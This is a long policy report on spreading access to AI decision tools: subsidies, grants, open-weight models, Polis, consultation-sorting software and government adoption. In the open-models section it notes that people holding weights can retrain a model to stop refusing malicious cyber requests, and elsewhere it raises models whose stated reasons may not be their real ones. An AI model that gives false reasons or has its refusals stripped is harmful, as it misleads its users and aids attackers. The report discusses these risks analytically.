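Governments can also buy access for a whole group of people. In September 2025 Estonia began AI Leap, a programme meant to give AI tools to 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and train 3,000 teachers in its first year. The state and private companies share the cost. Training the teachers addresses one weakness of Peru's laptop programme, although it's too early to assume that pupils will learn more.

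Companies sometimes provide free access without public money. In November 2025, OpenAI started offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go. When the year ends, users who have come to depend on the service must pay or go back to the free version.

A national scheme costs more per additional user if many people would have bought a subscription anyway or never use the one they get. Suppose a country buys an $8 monthly plan for 10 million adults, at a cost of $960 million a year. If 2 million of them would have paid for it themselves, the government spends $120 a year for each additional subscriber, rather than the $96 annual price. If only half of the other 8 million use it, the cost per additional user is $240. The government could reduce this waste by paying only for accounts that people use, though it would have to decide how much use is enough to qualify.

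A more ambitious proposal, universal basic agency, would guarantee everyone an AI agent of adequate quality. O'Malley gives a reason to want something like it. If how much thinking people can apply to a problem comes to depend on the computing they can buy, as well as on their own brains, rich people will be able to do more of it than poor people.

But Sharp and colleagues point out that societies already tolerate very unequal access to lawyers and financial advisers, and ask whether AI agents deserve a stricter standard because one person can run so many of them. A guarantee would also have to define "adequate". The $10 run that checks a contract exceeds an $8 monthly budget, so giving every adult one such run a month would cost the government another $1.2 billion a year. The government would also have to keep raising the minimum if it wanted tenants' agents to keep up with landlords' agents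 as those improved.

Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring the performance gap between free and premium agents on the same tasks, and how many people use agents at each income level. These figures would at least show whether the minimum was falling behind. They might also show that free versions already do most of what a government wants to guarantee, in which case it could spend the money on people the free versions serve badly, such as speakers of minority languages.

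### A public agent or a voucher

The government could provide the agent directly or help people buy one from a company. Sharp and colleagues leave open which it should do. They note that governments have a mixed record of providing digital services, and that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock everyone into it and weaken competition.

A public agent could specialise in tasks that companies have little reason to do well, like finding every benefit a person is entitled to and filling in the forms. Its designers wouldn't need to keep users chatting or steer them towards a partner's products. But someone who wants to challenge a benefits decision may not trust an agent run by the government that made it. A single adviser used by the whole country would also be very useful to a president with authoritarian ambitions.

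Vouchers would let people choose an agent and switch if it served them badly. They would also be quicker to introduce than a public agent, since companies already sell agents. However, vouchers only help if good agents are available, and most people can't easily tell which one negotiates best. Participants in Project Deal, for example, barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. A sensible compromise would be to give people vouchers for general assistants that have passed an independent test, and to build a public agent only for jobs that no company does well. The government would also have to require suppliers to let users take their records with them, or few people would bother to switch.

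### Grants to people who build tools

Subscriptions and vouchers pay for tools that already exist. To get new ones built, a foundation or government can fund builders in advance. Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* did this on a small scale in 2025. It gave each fellow $25,000 to $50,000 and shared office space in the San Francisco Bay Area for 12 weeks. Fellows worked on pilot projects to help people find out what is true and coordinate with each other. According to a later reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, more fellowships were being considered but were uncertain, and several of the 2025 projects were continuing.

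The Future of Life Institute, a separate nonprofit, has funded work on a closely related problem, AI-enabled power concentration. Its $4 million programme was the only public grant round on the problem that 80,000 Hours knew of in September 2025, although more money was available privately. According to *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the institute invited academics and nonprofits in any country to apply in 2024 and expected to give most projects $100,000 to $500,000. It eventually funded 13 projects and has now allocated all the money.

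Most of the projects it describes are research or journalism, but some build tools. The newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup are expanding software that tracks AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. OpenMined is building a prototype that would let news organisations and research institutions keep control of their data and be paid each time an AI company queries it. The call for proposals invited designs for AI assistants loyal to individuals, but said that projects would probably not be compelling if they treated democratisation as merely making AI capabilities widely available. The funder evidently doubted that wide access alone would do much about power concentration.

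Two later funding rounds were larger. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered money for AI forecasting and for tools that support sound reasoning, such as fact-checkers. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports awards from a group of foundations concerned with AI and the public good. According to Cummings (2026), ten foundations pooled the money, gave $500,000 each, by invitation, to the first 12 recipients, and planned a $10 million open call for the summer.

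| Funder | Total | Typical award | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Foundation | Not announced | $25,000–$50,000 | First fellowship ended October 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Up to $4 million | $100,000–$500,000 | Allocated to 13 projects |
| Coefficient Giving | $8–10 million planned | $100,000–$1 million | Closed February 2026; fewer awards expected |
| Humanity AI | Over $18 million | $500,000 in first group | Announced May 2026 |

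Humanity AI's first grants went mostly to organisations that do advocacy and policy work, so only part of its $18 million is likely to produce decision-making tools. Coefficient Giving's round was closer to what Qureshi wanted, but in February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, the funder announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It still planned to evaluate the proposals it had received, but a team with a prototype that hoped to apply the following year would have had to look for money elsewhere.

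Coefficient Giving also expected companies to fix glaring factual errors, because customers complain about those, but to neglect subtle errors and biases that hardly affect sales. A grant could, for example, fund research into whether a model's stated reasons for a recommendation are its real ones. Researchers could change a fact the model gives as a reason and see whether the recommendation changes.

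A grant works best when a tool needs a short burst of work and then costs little to run. It works badly if each use is expensive. At $10 a run, 10,000 runs would use up $100,000, the full amount of one of the smaller grants that Coefficient Giving expected to make. The builder would then have to charge users, find another donor or close the service, and the users who most needed the subsidy would probably be the first to lose access.

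### Prizes, benchmarks and promises to buy

A funder that doesn't know who can build a tool can offer a prize for it. Anyone can enter, and the funder pays only if someone succeeds. The hobbyists who built seven of the ten best entries in one of Metaculus's tournaments might never have won a grant. But entrants have to work unpaid and buy their own computing, which excludes people without savings. The winner also has no obligation to keep the tool running.

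A prize needs a way to score entries. This is often a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that lets developers compare their systems and train them to do better. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, suggest that a prize for creating a good benchmark may achieve more than paying people to collect data directly. One good benchmark could influence the work of companies with thousands of times the funder's budget.

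The choice of score affects which tools developers build. In the bargain worth 120, a benchmark that scored each agent on its own side's gains would give the higher score to the one that won 72 and left the other firm with 48, so developers would build agents that bargain harder. If the benchmark scored only the total, that deal would score the same as an equal split. A benchmark for neutral mediators could score both the total and the smaller share, so that a tool couldn't do well by helping one side take advantage of the other.

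An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price once someone makes one that meets a certain standard. The best-known example is for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect against a major cause of pneumonia. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price manufacturers received for supplying poor countries. The vaccines were already close to market, so the donors mainly wanted companies to build enough capacity to make them.

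Treaty verification might suit this approach, because governments are almost the only customers. If ten of them each promised $5 million for a system that could check compliance without leaking military secrets, the combined $50 million would give companies a reason to build one. The governments would have to agree on the test in advance, and rivals may disagree about what counts as a leak. AI also changes much faster than vaccines. A system that costs $50 million to build this year might cost $5 million in two years, so the promise should have an expiry date and a price that falls over time.

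### Publicly funded computing

Governments also pay for the computers. The best-known programmes serve researchers and companies more than public watchdogs:

| | Programme | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024 and shares computing from government and private partners | Researchers and teachers |
| United Kingdom | AI Research Resource, including Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025 | Mainly researchers |
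| European Union | AI Factories, a network of 19 centres by October 2025, built around public supercomputers | Start-ups, small companies and researchers |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, which by 2025 offered more than 38,000 chips at about ₹65 an hour | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |

Only some of this computing is publicly owned. India approved about $1.2 billion over five years for its AI mission, which covers datasets and training as well as computing. It subsidises time on chips owned by private companies, which let it expand quickly, but the government would not keep those chips if the subsidy ended. Britain would still have its supercomputer in Bristol if funding stopped, though the machine will age fast.

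Cheap chips help people who want to train a model or use one very heavily. If an Indian watchdog qualified for eight chips at ₹65 (about $0.75) an hour each, running them continuously for 30 days would cost about $4,300, as much as 430 of the $10 agent runs. That could be a bargain for an organisation that needed 1,000 runs in that time, if an open-weight model did the job well enough and eight chips could keep up. But the organisation would also need an engineer to run the chips, and would pay for them even on days when it had no contracts to check.

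80,000 Hours recommends building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more actors can run AI systems. A government that owned the computers could still deny its critics access. To prevent this, an independent body could allocate computing time and reserve a share for auditors, courts and journalists. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly recommend persuading governments and company leaders to set aside computing power for the most valuable applications.

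### Do subsidies mostly benefit the suppliers?

Most of these programmes send money or customers to companies that already dominate AI, so they could concentrate the power they are meant to spread. A government that buys ten million subscriptions from one developer gives it revenue, data about what people need, and a generation of pupils who know its product best.

Subsidies are also less effective when computing is scarce. If a government had offered to buy more $200 ChatGPT subscriptions during the September 2026 shortage, the offer would not have created more computing, so OpenAI would have had to turn away other customers, raise prices or give everyone less.

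Defenders of subsidies can reply that rich customers will keep paying the big suppliers whatever the public sector does, and that without subsidies developers would have even less reason to build for courts or charities. The watchdog's $6,000 is far too small to strengthen a company that sells to banks. These arguments are strong for seats and credits for particular organisations, but weak for a national licence with a single supplier. A government can reduce the problem by letting people choose among suppliers, signing short contracts and requiring that users can move their data. Grants for new tools carry less of this risk, though many will still run on a big developer's model.

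### Does paying for tools speed up AI?

People who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe also object that money for better forecasting could produce training data or techniques that make AI more capable in general. Qureshi takes this objection seriously in an article for 80,000 Hours, noting that a system that is very good at forecasting may also be better at planning, and that AI systems that plan well could become dangerous.

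Qureshi replies that a few small projects could greatly improve society's ability to make wise decisions while adding very little to the billions of dollars companies already invest. Some acceleration of AI might also be worth accepting in return for better decisions. Coefficient Giving likewise judged that its funding was too modest to speed up AI much, and that work on accuracy and transparency was more likely to reduce catastrophic risk than increase it. It tried to avoid paying for abilities that would make AI systems more independent or deceptive.

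The argument that grants are too small to do much harm is convincing when they pay for a charity's subscriptions or a better interface for a fact-checker. It is much less convincing for benchmarks, which appeal to funders because a small sum can redirect the work of very large companies. A $200,000 benchmark for long-term strategic planning could speed up development of the ability that Qureshi worries about. Coefficient Giving named both training data and the incentive to score higher on benchmarks as ways its grants might backfire.

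A funder can therefore learn more by asking what developers could do with the results than by comparing budgets. A system that traces a quotation to its original source would help a newspaper and probably teach a model little about gaining power. A large collection of successful negotiation strategies is riskier, because a developer could train a model on it and sell the improved negotiator to whoever pays most.

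## Open models, open software and shared standards

Unlike a subscription, a published model or program remains usable after the funding ends, which makes openness attractive to anyone who wants to spread decision-making tools. But "open" can mean at least four different things, and a town council that gets one of them may still lack the others.

| What is open | Example | What it mainly widens | What users still need |
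|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Amazon's Ergo | Availability, because the developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy, and quantity, because there is no usage cap | Powerful computers, or a company that rents them out |
| An application | Polis, which maps opinion | Quality, because users get the software that organises the work | Someone to run it, and often a model |
| A public model, made by a government or university | Switzerland's Apertus | Availability, especially in neglected languages | Computers, and money for a successor |
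| A standard | A common format for sending requests to models | Quality, through connections to records and services, and availability when a supplier fails | A good model or agent to connect |

Open weights can come with conditions. The licence for Amazon's Ergo lets people run, modify and share the model without a fee, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). But a company that wants to sell access to the model needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its corporate group has revenue above $20 million a year. Amazon can therefore limit competition from the large hosting companies best able to undercut its own cloud service.

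### How far behind are open-weight models?

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones on the group's general capability index by about three months in October 2025 and by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

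More recent measurements cover narrower skills and mostly show a longer lag. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for hacking and cyber defence. In September, it was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

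The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a council's own problem.

When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo on 1 December, it published scores that show the same pattern. The first three rows below are coding tests, and the last covers professional work. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are closed models from Anthropic, and the other four have open weights.

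| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 71.3 |
| AI SWE, private | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, private | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 |
| GDPval-AA, public | 86.2 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 90.8 |

Amazon took the private tasks from its own businesses, which may explain why Ergo beats Kimi on them but loses to Kimi on the public tests. That bias can't explain why the closed models did so much better, since Amazon had no reason to favor its competitors.

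On the longest tasks, Ergo succeeded less than a third as often as Fable 5.2, but it easily beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April and which scored 7.3. A lag of some months can therefore mean a very large difference in what a model can do. On professional work, all six models scored within seven points of one another, and GPT-5.5 was only about a point below the lowest of them. Either open models are already good enough for much ordinary office work, or the test is too easy to distinguish between the models. A research office that needs a briefing could probably use any of the six, but one that wants an agent to work through ten years of contracts has a good reason to pay for a closed model.

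The best open model can also change within days. Mistral, a French company, called Mistral Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding when it published the weights in late October. It reported a score of 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, one point ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. By 5 November, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. On the same test, Amazon measured Kimi at 63.3 per cent and Mistral's model at 30.1, rather than the 41 Mistral reported, so scores from different companies are hard to compare.

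The open-weight model Kimi scored 55 in October on an index of general ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

### When a cheaper model saves money

Ergo cost $1.41 per task on AI SWE, about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, but it failed more often. The Rundown AI advises buyers to count the cost of retries and human review.

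If someone repeats each task until a result passes, and a person checks every attempt, Ergo would need about 1.5 attempts on average (1/0.654) and Opus about 1.2. If each check costs *c* dollars, one accepted result costs (1.41 + *c*)/0.654 with Ergo and (14.10 + *c*)/0.853 with Opus. Ergo is cheaper until *c* reaches about $40, or 48 minutes of work at $50 an hour. This calculation favors Ergo, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Cheap open models therefore suit work that someone can check quickly, such as finding every contract that lacks a signature.

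The public-contracts watchdog that pays $10 for each run of Fable 5.2 could pay much less with Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens the model reads, $0.20 per million it rereads from storage and $10 per million it writes, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). If Kimi used the same number of tokens as Fable, each run would cost $3.25, and 1,000 runs a month would cost $3,250 instead of $10,000.

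Open models aren't always the cheapest, however. In July 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026). About a week later, three closed models matched or undercut that price. Competition from open models may have pushed those prices down, which would also benefit people who never download a model.

### The computers a free model needs

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters. Storing each one in two bytes, a common format, takes 2,000 gigabytes of memory, while a high-end gaming graphics card from 2025 has 32 gigabytes. Developers can shrink a model by rounding its parameters, a technique called quantisation. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the total to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

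Mistral's Large 4 model uses only about 50 billion of its parameters at a time, which reduces the calculation needed for each word. But the computer has to hold all one trillion in memory, because different words use different parameters. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the quantised version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips. Ergo is slightly larger, at 1.1 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi in the three-trillion class, so it would need about three times as much memory as Large 4.

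If each chip costs $4 an hour to rent, four of them cost about $11,500 for 30 days, not including an engineer's pay. For the same money, the watchdog could buy about 3,500 runs from a company that hosts the model at Kimi's prices. The watchdog needs only 1,000 runs a month, so paying a hosting company is much cheaper, because many customers share the machines. A bank that keeps the chips busy all day could easily justify renting them.

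Most small organisations will therefore benefit from open weights through companies that compete to host the same model. That competition may take time to develop. Amazon has optimised its open-weight model Ergo for its own chips, and it was unclear at launch how easily others could run it, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch.

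An organisation can also wait for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A local newspaper with one good card might therefore run a model about a year behind the frontier at almost no cost beyond electricity. That could be fine for searching its own archive, but it would be a serious handicap in negotiations with a company using the latest model.

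### Polis and the Uber dispute

Some open tools need far less computing power. Polis, for example, is an open-source program that shows where a large group agrees and disagrees. An organiser chooses a topic and writes a few opening statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time and can add their own. They cannot reply to each other, which removes a common way for quarrels to start.

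Polis then makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike appear close together. A clustering program divides the map into opinion groups. The organiser sees which statements divide the groups and which appeal to all of them.

To find broad agreement, Polis multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a statement. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100:

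| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Polis's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

Statement A wins a simple vote, but statement B scores much higher on Polis's measure because the small group supports it too. This gives people a reason to write statements that their opponents can accept. Polis also makes a small correction for groups in which few people have voted.

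In 2015, vTaiwan, a project run by civic-minded programmers with the Taiwanese government, used Polis to discuss Uber. Participants began in opposing camps but came to agree on demands such as proper insurance and fair rules for all drivers. The government drew on the results when it wrote rules for app-based taxis. The dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service for two months in 2017 after the government raised its fines.

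Participants in a Polis consultation usually choose themselves, so the map shows the opinions of whoever took part. The organiser also decides which statements to remove. A government can ignore the result, and vTaiwan, for example, had no power to make law. The code was free, but vTaiwan relied heavily on volunteers and became much less active after its first few years.

### Reading 2,000 replies and forecasting a question

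Polis works with votes, but most public consultations produce long written answers. The UK government's AI incubator has published the code of ThemeFinder, which sorts such answers by theme. A language model reads the answers in batches and suggests themes, then merges duplicates and rewrites the list more clearly. Officials can correct the list before the model assigns each answer to one or more themes. The output is a table showing how many people raised each point and in which answers.

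The Scottish Government tried Consult, the tool built on this code, in a 2025 consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. More than 2,000 people replied. The tool found nearly the same themes as officials did when they analysed the replies themselves. Counting themes can still mislead, because one engineer's explanation of why a flood barrier will fail may matter more than 500 replies from people who like its design.

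An opposition research office could use the same code to check the government's summary. If 2,000 answers averaged 300 tokens, each reading of the full set would cost $1.20 at Kimi's prices. But the office would need the answers themselves, and governments often publish only a summary.

Metaculus gives away a template for forecasting bots. The program takes a question and the rules for settling it, searches for recent news, and prompts a model several times for a probability. It then combines the answers and submits the result. Anyone can change the instructions, the search service or the model. In early 2025, a bot that Metaculus built from this simple design with OpenAI's o1 finished ahead of the other bots in its tournament. A small charity could therefore start with a decent design, although it would still have to pay for the searches and the model.

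### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team published the weights, the training code and details of the training data, so outsiders can study how they built the model. The data covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Romansh has only tens of thousands of speakers, so a company would earn very little by supporting it.

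Seger and colleagues describe an earlier model of this kind, BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteers developed over a year with money from the French government. It worked in 46 languages.

Apertus was easy to get from the start. The telecoms company Swisscom offered it to business customers, and a non-profit called Public AI put it on a website for everyone else. Its use is harder to measure. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, counts downloads, but a hospital might download the model once for 5,000 staff, and a hobbyist might download it five times and never use it.

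The larger Apertus model is less than a tenth the size of Mistral Large 4, and it was well behind the best closed models when it came out. It makes sense for translating a notice into Romansh, or for an agency that must show what data its model learned from, but it would be a poor choice for negotiating against a company that uses Opus 5.5.

A rich country has the hardware within reach to build a public model closer to the frontier, but keeping up with new releases would be harder. Mistral trained its model in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus has more than 10,000 chips, though of an earlier generation. Three more weeks of training raised Mistral's Terminal-Bench score from 28 to 41 per cent, but its model still fell behind Kimi a week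 later. A public laboratory would have to pay skilled staff and reserve much of its supercomputer for new versions every few months, while other scientists waited their turn.

### Agents that work for the user

An agent's owner and its user may have different interests. If an online shop provides the agent that helps a customer choose a fridge, the agent may favour fridges that earn the shop more. In 2025, Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar proposed "agent advocates", agents that users control and that serve their interests. They warned that agents controlled by the big platforms could increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave those platforms. To make advocates possible, they called for public access to computing, standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation of the market.

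Interoperability means that products from different makers work together. One form of it, switching models without rewriting software, is already fairly easy. Many developers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so Willison could test Kimi with a general-purpose program by supplying a new address, a key and the model's name. An organisation that built its contract checker this way could change supplier in an afternoon, though it would have to test the new model's answers. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is another shared format, used to connect models to databases and other software.

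It can also mean letting a user's agent into someone else's website, and there the main obstacles are legal and commercial. Kolt and Lazar are among the authors of a 2026 paper with Pattison that proposes three rules:

- Delegation: if a user is entitled to use a service, the user's authenticated agent should normally be able to use it too.
- Transparency: agents should declare their purpose and whom they represent, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents.
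- Proportional restriction: a platform should limit agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means available.

Under these rules, a ticket site with overloaded servers could limit how many requests each agent made per minute, but it couldn't ban all agents for ignoring its advertisements.

American law currently gives platforms much more freedom. Pattison and colleagues describe how companies forbid automated access in their terms of service and can sue over agents that get around technical barriers. In a preliminary ruling in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, the emerging test required an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform, so Amazon could refuse an agent sent by its own customer.

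Platforms do have legitimate worries, because criminals can disguise their software as an ordinary customer's agent and heavy automated traffic costs money. Open banking in Britain suggests that a regulator can deal with these problems. Since 2018, the largest banks have had to let customers share account data with other companies through a secure connection, and those companies need authorisation from the financial regulator. Millions of people use open banking. An online shop has less reason than a bank to be so strict, but it could use a similar register of approved agents.

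A right of access also needs a limit on quantity. If a lobbying firm could send 10,000 agents to a public consultation, it would gain far more from that right than a resident with one agent. A consultation website could limit each person or organisation to a fixed number of submissions, however many agents they used.

### Does openness spread power?

Suppose the data-centre developer and the local newspaper both download Mistral Large 4. The developer trains the model on records of its past negotiations and runs 100 copies on its 400 suitable chips. The newspaper has none, so it pays a hosting company for a few runs. Sharp and colleagues expect richer organisations to keep this advantage in computing power and engineering.

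Open weights therefore do little to create parity, but they limit how far behind the newspaper can fall. As long as somebody keeps publishing good models, anyone who can pay a hosting company is at most some months behind the frontier on most tasks. No law or contract guarantees that somebody will. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI's data lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service.

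Defenders of openness can also argue that users keep the models they download, even if the supplier withdraws its service. Moonshot plans to retire its hosted K2 models by the end of December 2026, according to TrustList. Customers of that service will have to move, but anyone who downloaded the K2 weights can keep using them. A government might value the same protection if it feared that a foreign supplier would cut it off during a dispute. The protection is incomplete, since users' own governments could still forbid them to use a foreign model, and new versions might stop arriving.

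Privacy is another good reason to use open models. A parliamentary committee investigating an AI company wouldn't want to send its draft questions to that company's computers. It could run an open model on its own machines, or rent time from a host with no stake in the inquiry. Renting is cheaper but requires trusting the host. A committee that runs its own model also has to secure the machines, maintain the software around the model and replace the model when it becomes outdated, so a single grant for equipment won't be enough.

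The permanence that protects these users also makes mistakes impossible to undo. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, but someone leaked them within a week. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can change or withdraw it that day, but it can't do the same to copies on other people's computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore describes openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

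Open models already pose this danger in hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Mistral reports that its model refuses about 97 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but people with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

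Defenders also use open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic, replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Open models lag closed ones by some months, which gives the hospital time to fix its systems if someone with a frontier model helps it during those months.

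Developers can reduce the danger only before they publish. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and government authorities before releasing its weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. That should be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because anyone restoring the skill would have to find suitable data and pay to retrain a model with trillions of parameters. Polis and ThemeFinder carry much less of this risk, so governments can share them freely without first settling who should have the most dangerous models.

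## Getting tools into legislatures, courts, agencies and civil society

A parliamentary clerk can download a free program in a minute but may wait a year for permission to use it at work. Before a public body can benefit from an AI tool, someone has to buy it, approve it, connect it to the right records and teach staff to use it. An institutional adoption programme is an organised effort to take these steps inside a public body or association.

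Some institutions exist to check others, so it matters how fast each adopts AI relative to the others. Suppose a ministry issues 50 regulations a year and a parliamentary committee has time to examine 25. If AI helps the ministry draft 150 a year and the committee still examines 25, the committee's coverage falls from half to a sixth. Even if AI doubled the committee's capacity, it would examine only a third.

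### Hadshar's case for equipping several branches

Rose Hadshar described this concern in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and Hadshar doubts that they will automatically keep working against people with vast AI workforces. Today, anyone who wants to stage a coup needs many others to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems replaced the officials who would have objected or told a journalist, that obstacle would disappear.

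Hadshar argues against governments avoiding AI, because they would then fall behind companies, which could get whatever they wanted. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Hadshar would especially like the legislature and judiciary to have "really great AI systems", so that the executive isn't the only branch with them. Hadshar also wants investigative journalists to have the best models. Other measures Hadshar favours are training government AI systems to follow the law, and procurement rules that require safety checks.

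Hadshar is more confident about these aims than about any particular way to achieve them, and would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving today. But institutions adopt technology slowly. According to FedScoop, the US House of Representatives spent more than two years investigating AI tools before it launched Microsoft's Copilot assistant in September 2025. A legislature that waits until it urgently needs a tool may get it too late.

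In a parliamentary system, the government usually controls a majority of the seats, so a programme to equip the legislature may mostly help the government's supporters if that majority runs it. Opposition offices, audit bodies and committees need access that the majority can't withdraw. Hadshar, like Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, grants that coordination tools could help the wrong people. Hadshar also warns that weakening one powerful group may strengthen another. These dangers are much smaller for a tool that compares a bill with existing law than for one that plans political strategy.

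### Choosing a decision before choosing a tool

A good adoption programme begins with a decision that someone wants to improve. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the national government, has far more public tenders to oversee than its auditors can read. It uses a program called Alice that searches new procurement notices every day and emails auditors about suspicious ones. Alice predates modern chatbots and is much simpler, but it helps auditors decide what to examine first.

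Programmes often stall at this step because an institution buys a general assistant for everyone and leaves staff to find a use for it. A trainer of congressional staff told AEI, a Washington think tank, that one of the most common early uses was inventing acronyms for bill names.

The British government has built tools for more specific jobs. In January 2025 it announced Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants. One of them, Consult, sorts replies to consultations, and the Scottish Government later tried it. An independent review of the water industry received more than 50,000 responses. The government reported that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

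Humphrey also includes Parlex, which searches decades of parliamentary debates to help officials manage bills through Parliament, for example by anticipating MPs' objections. An opposition MP would gain from an equally good tool for finding what ministers have promised and what they said when earlier bills failed.

### A year of ChatGPT for a dollar

Small offices often stall at procurement because they have nobody to run a tender. Large ones may spend years specifying a custom system that is obsolete on delivery. For this reason, Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, urged Congress not to pay for custom AI models through multi-year contracts (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

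The US government removed much of this obstacle for its own agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, negotiates shared deals through a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to offer its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year (Washington Technology, *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*, 2025). Google and Anthropic soon made similar offers.

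| Supplier | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage for 27 months from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage, announced October 2026 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |

*GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports the Anthropic terms, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports the latest Google extension.

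Agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026. In September, GSA said roughly 3.5 million federal employees had expanded access, and credited the AI deals with $1.4 billion of OneGov's $1.68 billion in savings. Neither figure measures whether agencies work better. OpenAI counted just over a million users across federal, state and local government, so many people with access may not use its tool. The savings figure also depends on what agencies would otherwise have paid, and many would surely have bought less at full price.

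### Waiting for security approval

Security review stops tools that leak confidential records, but it has also delayed programmes in Congress more than anything else has. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the House's administrators banned Copilot in March 2024 because it might send House data to unapproved cloud services. About 18 months later, Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the House would offer up to 6,000 one-year licences. Offices could sign up from January 2026.

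Wilson told Congress that House approval often takes more than a year, and that some requests never get a formal answer. Every tool goes through the same assessment, whether it is a minor update or a new system that reads constituents' letters. Epoch AI's recent estimates of the lag between the best closed and open-weight models are all under a year. A House office could therefore fall further behind by waiting for a closed model than by using an open one immediately.

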